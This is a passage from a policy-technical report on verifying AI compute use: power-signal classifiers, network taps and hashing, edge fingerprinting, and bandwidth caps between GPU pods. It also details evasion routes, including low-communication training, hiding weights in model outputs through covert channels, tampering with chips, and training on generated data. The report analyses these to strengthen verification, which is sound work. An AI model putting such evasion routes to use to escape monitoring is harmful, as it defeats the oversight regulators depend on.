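A sensible provider would wait for a consistent pattern. If errors were random, about four of an inference job's 120 windows in an hour would be flagged, compared with nearly all of an undisguised training job's, so the provider could easily tell them apart. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a 1% error rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day, but a test that combined the evidence from all the windows raised only three in 2,000 simulated days.

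Real errors are unlikely to be random, however. If a classifier mistakes one tenant's prefill for training, it will probably do so all day, and more readings will only make the mistake look more convincing. The false-alarm rate per job could therefore be well below 3.06% for familiar work and close to 100% for a few unusual services. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time. With so little data, he could not rule out six false alarms per hour of active inference.

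A provider can reduce alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but it would then miss more training. It can also check fewer tenants. If it applied the classifier only to its 50 largest customers, as the approach of Heim and colleagues would suggest, a 3.06% error rate per customer would produce one or two false alarms, few enough to resolve by asking those customers what they are running. But this would again leave out the tenant who rents a single NVL72.

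## Taps and bandwidth limits at the edge of the rack

Port counters, GPU readings and power meters help a provider that trusts its own equipment. An outside verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, may not trust the provider, which could alter the readings to protect a tenant. Researchers have proposed that the verifier install its own network taps to copy or fingerprint traffic. They have also proposed strictly limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which would make inspecting the traffic unnecessary. Rack-scale hardware complicates both ideas, because the heaviest traffic in an NVL72 never reaches the links where a tap or a limit would be easiest to install.

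### Where a tap could go

Baker and colleagues warn that taps on NVLink or GPU memory would record the most data but be the hardest to build. Manufacturers put the GPU and its memory in a single package, which leaves little room for another device. Network cards, InfiniBand links and switches have more open specifications and more modular designs, and they carry less data, around 100 GB/s per tap.

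Neither kind of tap could store everything it copied. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap would fill a 1 TB drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. In a GB200 rack, each GPU can exchange 1.8 TB/s over NVLink, counting both directions, which would fill the drive in about 0.6 seconds. The GPU's network card can carry 100 GB/s, also counting both directions, which would fill it in 10 seconds. Taps on every NVLink in the rack would together fill about 130 drives per second at peak. The taps would therefore have to keep random samples or process the data as it passed.

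The verifier would then have to interpret the samples. In the procedure Baker and colleagues outline, the taps also record some of the kernels, the small programs that tell the GPUs what to calculate. The verifier re-runs a few of these on secured hardware and checks whether the cluster ran only the work its operator declared. Baker and colleagues call this last check an unsolved problem.

A tap can save space by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if the data changed. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a prototype that does this on an Ethernet link. An ordinary 32-core server kept up with artificial traffic at 400 Gb/s when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were shorter. With a 16-byte hash for each 1,500-byte packet, a busy link would produce about 0.5 GB of hashes per second in each direction, so a 1 TB drive could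 hold about half an hour of hashes from one direction.

The prototype would be impractical for a whole cluster. Each link needs its own server, about two rack units high. The 72 network cards in one GB200 rack would need 144 units, or roughly three more racks. Amodo Design doubts that this approach would suit sites with 10,000 or more links, and expects some of those sites to need specialized chips.

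A hash is also useless unless someone can later produce the original data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), considers it infeasible to store all the traffic between GPUs. The operator could try to recreate the traffic by rerunning the computation, but even a tiny difference in the result would change the hash. Cankaya suggests that taps on the GPU network might store samples of the data instead of hashes.

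### Copper cables inside the rack

The NVLink cables in an NVL72 are also harder to tap than the links between racks because they are copper. Links between racks usually use optical fiber, and a simple splitter can divert some of the light to a tap without interrupting the signal. A tap on a copper link has to decode the electrical signal and then send it on, at very high speed and with almost no delay.

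Cankaya considers two ways to copy NVLink traffic for monitoring. NVIDIA could modify the NVSwitch chip to send a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port. This wouldn't slow communication between the GPUs, but only NVIDIA could make the change. Alternatively, a verifier could insert retimers, chips that clean up a weakened signal and send it on. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and their manufacturers would have to add an output for the copied data. Cankaya expects either option to be costly and to take at least a year of work before manufacturing could start.

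Cankaya estimates that optical taps on the scale-out fabric would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's price, depending on how close the taps are to the GPUs. Such taps could sample the gradient exchange between racks, but they would miss any job that fits in one rack or TPU pod. Cankaya therefore expects verifiers to rely more on the storage network and the data center's connection to the outside world as scale-up domains grow.

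### Fingerprinting data at the data center's edge

The fingerprinting design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026 assumes that physical monitoring has ruled out any connection to the outside world except the tapped ones. For outgoing data, it works as follows:

1. Data from the servers passes through a gateway device before the data center encrypts it for the outside world.
2. The device replaces parts of the packet headers that could carry hidden messages, such as port numbers. The operator and verifier generate the replacement values together, so neither can choose them.
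3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to send messages through their timing.
4. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only those to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else was sent.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator supplies the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that the hashes match.

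Enough successful checks would show that the data leaving the building came from declared work. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would catch at least one false record with 96% probability. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes using network taps to capture evidence and random sampling to limit how much of it must be checked.

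The size of the scale-up domain doesn't affect this design, because the boundary is around the whole building. An operator could still secretly train a model in a single rack, but would have trouble getting the weights out. If the operator left the model in place and sold access to it, its answers should fail the replay. Cankaya and colleagues defer taps on the GPU fabric to later work.

However, an operator could hide information in a language model's ordinary answers. Repeated runs of the same model can differ slightly, so a replay has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could send out 40 Mb/s this way, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. At the same rate, the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-weight model, which is small enough to train in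 one rack, would leak in less than an hour. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could remove most of this hidden capacity.

No one appears to have built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 Mb/s, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100 Gb/s link at the edge of a data center. They note that other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 Gb/s. Storage looks affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving a language model, they estimate the operator would need at most 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

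The design probably suits a company that runs its own models better than it suits a cloud provider. It requires the operator to declare every job and keep the original data, but a provider's tenants often hold both the data and the encryption keys.

### A bandwidth limit between pods

A verifier could also limit what a rack can contribute to a larger job without seeing inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes dividing a data center into pods of about 128 chips. Chips within a pod would communicate at full speed, but the connections between pods would be too slow for joint training. Inspectors and security cameras would check that the slow connections stayed in place, without needing access to anyone's code, weights or data.

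The idea works because text takes up far less space than gradients. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with Llama 3.1 405B. They use a pod of 128 H100 GPUs because Meta spread each copy of the model over that many for most of its training. Each training step takes about 6.2 seconds, and in that time each pod has to send and receive 812 GB of gradients, or about 131 GB/s each way.

The inference estimate starts from Meta's report that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens per second. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the pod needs only 85 KB/s. Generating text needs even less. Ordinary training therefore requires about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

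Scher and Thiergart also consider a developer who tries to evade the limit with low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo. They assume that pods exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. Each pod then sends 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, which is just above what inference needs and about 100 times less than low-communication training needs. Under the cap, each compressed exchange would take 18 hours instead of about 10 minutes.

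A developer could instead put different layers of one very large model in different pods and send only intermediate results between them. In an example with 128 pods, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression made this 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

The cap would have to cover every connection out of the pod, which in a GB200 rack includes the 72 cards for the scale-out fabric and the 36 that connect the compute trays to the storage and management network. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone might be enough for low-communication training.

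O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar limit that the chips themselves could enforce, with each chip communicating only with a fixed set of other chips or with no more than a set number. They warn that a developer might need to tamper with only a few devices to get around this limit, since those devices could then carry averaged gradients from one pod to another. A fixed set would also make broken chips harder to replace.

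### One rack is larger than the proposed pod

The 128-chip limit makes less sense for newer hardware. In 16-bit precision without sparsity, an H100 has a peak of about 0.99 PFLOP/s and a GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs, has a peak of 180 PFLOP/s, so one rack has the peak compute of about 180 H100s. A limit of 128 chips per pod would permit 128 GB200 GPUs, equal to about 320 H100s.

A limit based on computing power would avoid this problem, but it would require pods smaller than a rack. The table below shows how much of each rack would match the computing power of 128 H100s at the same precision. The last column rounds down to whole compute trays of four GPUs.

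| Rack and precision | H100s equal to one rack | GPUs equal to 128 H100s | Largest pod of whole trays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 16-bit or 8-bit | 182 | 50 | 48 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 291 | 31 | 28 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 637 | 14 | 12 GPUs |

NVLink partitions could divide a rack into groups of these sizes, which would still have enough memory for inference on large models. Twelve Vera Rubin GPUs have about 3.4 TB, while DeepSeek-V3's weights take up less than 0.7 TB in 8-bit precision. But a tenant could no longer use NVLink to spread a model's experts across all 72 GPUs.

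Partitions also depend on software that the provider or tenant controls, so they don't give an outside verifier the physical evidence that Scher and Thiergart want. The trays in each partition have their own network cards, so the cap would also have to apply between partitions of the same rack. A data center could avoid some of these problems by using 8-GPU servers. Six servers with the same type of GPU as a GB200 rack would equal about 120 H100s, and inspectors could see which cables connected them.

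On Google's hardware, the effect of a bandwidth cap depends heavily on where it is applied. A full Ironwood pod equals about 21,500 H100s, more than the roughly 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3, so a cap on traffic leaving the pod would do little to prevent large training runs. If the cap applied to each 64-chip block instead, each capped unit would equal about 150 H100s, fairly close to the original proposal. Optical switches already connect these blocks, so a verifier might be able to check that the links between them were disconnected.

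A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), avoids part of the problem by defining a cluster more broadly. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have more than 25 Gb/s of total bandwidth between separate machines, or are networked to work together. An NVL72 is clearly a single cluster under this definition, no matter how its owner partitions it. The bandwidth test alone would be weak, since 25 Gb/s is about 240 times what Scher and Thiergart estimate low-communication training needs. The draft therefore relies on its other two tests to catch distant machines that train together slowly.

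### Whether the cap leaves room for inference

Newer hardware also processes text faster, so its inference traffic could exceed a fixed cap. If inference speed rose in line with 16-bit computing power, a GB200 rack running Llama 3.1 405B would need about 121 KB/s for its prompts, just under the cap of 125 KB/s, and a Vera Rubin rack would need about 193 KB/s. Training would also speed up, so the gap between the bandwidth needed for gradients and for tokens might stay similar, but regulators would have to adjust the cap for each hardware generation.

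The choice of model matters even more. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their figure comes from only 16 GPUs and that larger pods may be more efficient. DeepSeek has since reported much higher speeds for its V3 and R1 models, which use only 37 billion weights per token. According to figures Cankaya cites, a server with eight H800 GPUs, which have the same peak computing power as H100s, reads about 73,700 tokens per second or generates about 14,800. At 17 bits per token, 128 of these GPUs would need about 20 Mb/s to read prompts or 4 Mb/s to send answers, both well above the 1 Mb/s cap.

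If regulators raised the cap to 20 Mb/s, it would be only about a fifth of the 105 Mb/s (13.1 MB/s) estimated for low-communication training. This comparison is rough because it uses one model for inference and another for training. Compression could restore some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart think it could shrink tokens to less than one bit each, which would bring the prompts close to the original cap and the answers below it. The margin between inference and a determined attempt at training still looks much smaller than the factor of 1.5 million suggests.

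### Loading models and training on generated data

Some ordinary uses of a pod would also need more bandwidth than the limit allows. Loading Llama 3.1 405B through a 1 Mb/s connection would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that would occasionally allow full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. But pods could also use these periods to combine their training results. With 6.2-second steps, they would train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. In the DiLoCo experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, exchanging every 500 steps worked well for a model with 150 million weights, but a later test with 1.1 billion weights gave worse results at that interval. An interval of 28,000 steps is therefore far longer than those experiments support.

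The bandwidth limit also makes it hard to send images and video. A 1 MB image would take eight seconds to leave the pod, so the whole pod could send only about 10,800 images a day. Scher and Thiergart suggest that most pods could handle only text, while pods that produced other media would receive additional oversight.

They are less certain about future training methods. They estimate the savings from low-communication training by multiplying figures from separate experiments, including a compression result from fine-tuning rather than pre-training. Better methods could require a lower cap, which might interfere with inference. They still think such methods are unlikely to close the gap completely.

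Generated training data could make the bandwidth limit less effective even if distributed training did not improve, because the pods that produce it would only need to send out tokens, as they do when serving customers. A pod training on that text could receive about 5 billion tokens a day through the 1 Mb/s connection, or about a trillion in 200 days. A short period at full speed would be enough to load all of them. The limit would still restrict how many chips could update the same weights together, but not how much computation went into the training data.
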